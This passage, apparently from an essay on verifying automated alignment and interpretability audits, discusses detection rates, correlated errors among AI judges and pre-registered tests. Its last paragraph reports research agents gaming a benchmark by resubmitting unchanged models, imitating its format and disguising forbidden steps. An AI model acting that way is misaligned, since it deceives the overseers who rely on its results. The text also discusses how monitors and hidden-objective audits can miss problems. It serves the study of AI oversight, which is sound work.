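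This calculation also matters for a negative report. If 10% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit with a 42% detection rate and a 1% false-accusation rate finds nothing, the probability that the audited model has one drops only from 10% to 6%.

### Predictions on cases the agent has not tested

An agent can correctly report that a model has a hidden objective but misidentify it, for example by blaming a commercial bias when the planted goal is something else. The reviewer can test the explanation by checking whether it predicts held-out cases, as in the reward-model game, but the test has to be hard enough for a wrong explanation to fail.

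MechEvalAgent's generalisability checks can easily pass a false finding. A finding passes if it holds for at least one new example, and the checking agent has up to three tries at finding a suitable model or dataset. If a false finding's prediction had a 30% chance of coming true by luck on each try, the finding would pass about 66% of the time. All 20 of the research agents' projects passed, including some that did not support their own conclusions.

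A better test fixes the predictions in advance and counts every failure. The reviewer should choose cases on which a rival explanation makes a different prediction, and run them on an ordinary model as well.

### Agreement between independent runs

A reviewer can also run the agent several times and see whether the runs reach the same conclusion. Agreement is good evidence only if the runs make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. It estimates that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

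That estimate matches a standard formula for $n$ judges with an average correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, or about 4.8. At that correlation, a thousand judges would still provide less information than five independent ones.

Ten runs of one auditing agent are probably more alike than ten different judges, because the runs share a language model, instructions and tools. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ten runs would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes also become more similar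 as models become more capable, so the problem may get worse with better agents.

The reviewer can make the runs less correlated by setting them up differently. One run might use another developer's model, another might have no access to the training data, and a third might use only chat. If an agent that only chats with the target and an agent that only reads its features both conclude that reward models are involved, their agreement is much better evidence than the same conclusion from ten identical runs. Bai and colleagues treat disagreement between runs as a sign that a person should look more closely.

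### Errors that agents and reviewers share

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that checks like these could still let serious errors through, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their concern is a plan in which AI agents do the research that decides whether the next model is safe to deploy. Their argument has four steps:

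1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model would misbehave where it matters, so researchers rely on proxies, such as probes and model organisms.
2. Deciding how much a proxy reveals, and combining many pieces of evidence, are tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't train an agent to do them well by rewarding answers that people approve of.
3. The agents' research will therefore contain errors that reviewers don't notice.
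4. Most sciences correct such errors through later work. Here, the error might come to light only after somebody has deployed a dangerous model.

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in an agent's research to be harder to find. Training for human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the target model that it is being tested. Agents produce more work than people can read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

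The argument also applies to combining sound results. Suppose ten audits of a model all find nothing, and each has a 20% chance of missing a hidden objective. If the audits are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten assume the objective would appear as an SAE feature, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false. If every audit fails when it is false, the chance that all ten miss the objective is at least 5%, and nothing in any single report would reveal the problem.

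The first two checks offer little protection here. A rerun repeats the assumption, and an audit of clean models measures false positives, not missed objectives. Planting objectives in other models can measure misses, but only for the kinds of objective someone thought to plant.

#### The reply from tests fixed in advance

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more optimistic about experimental work, arguing that much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He also thinks, however, that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than research in other fields.

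The strongest practical check on an agent's report is to let tests that people set in advance decide whether the agent is right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and could not change the paper afterwards. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or the paper left out an important detail. A separate program scored the trained model, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For all ten faults, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

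This design still needs human judgement, but most of it happens when people choose the tests, before a persuasive report can influence them. A reviewer of interpretability agents could do the same. The agent would submit its explanation and predictions, and a program would test them on passages, interventions and prompts that the reviewer had withheld from the agent.

This works well for claims about when a feature is active, what it causes and how the model behaves, because a program can measure the result in each case. It works less well for claims about a model's objective. The predictions are measurable, but somebody still has to decide which situations would reveal the objective, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust that kind of judgement. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

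Their agents also tried to cheat. A second monitor, which read the transcripts after each run, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, and in others it had imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its fault, and none became a reported method. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed each case, was also the model the agents ran on.
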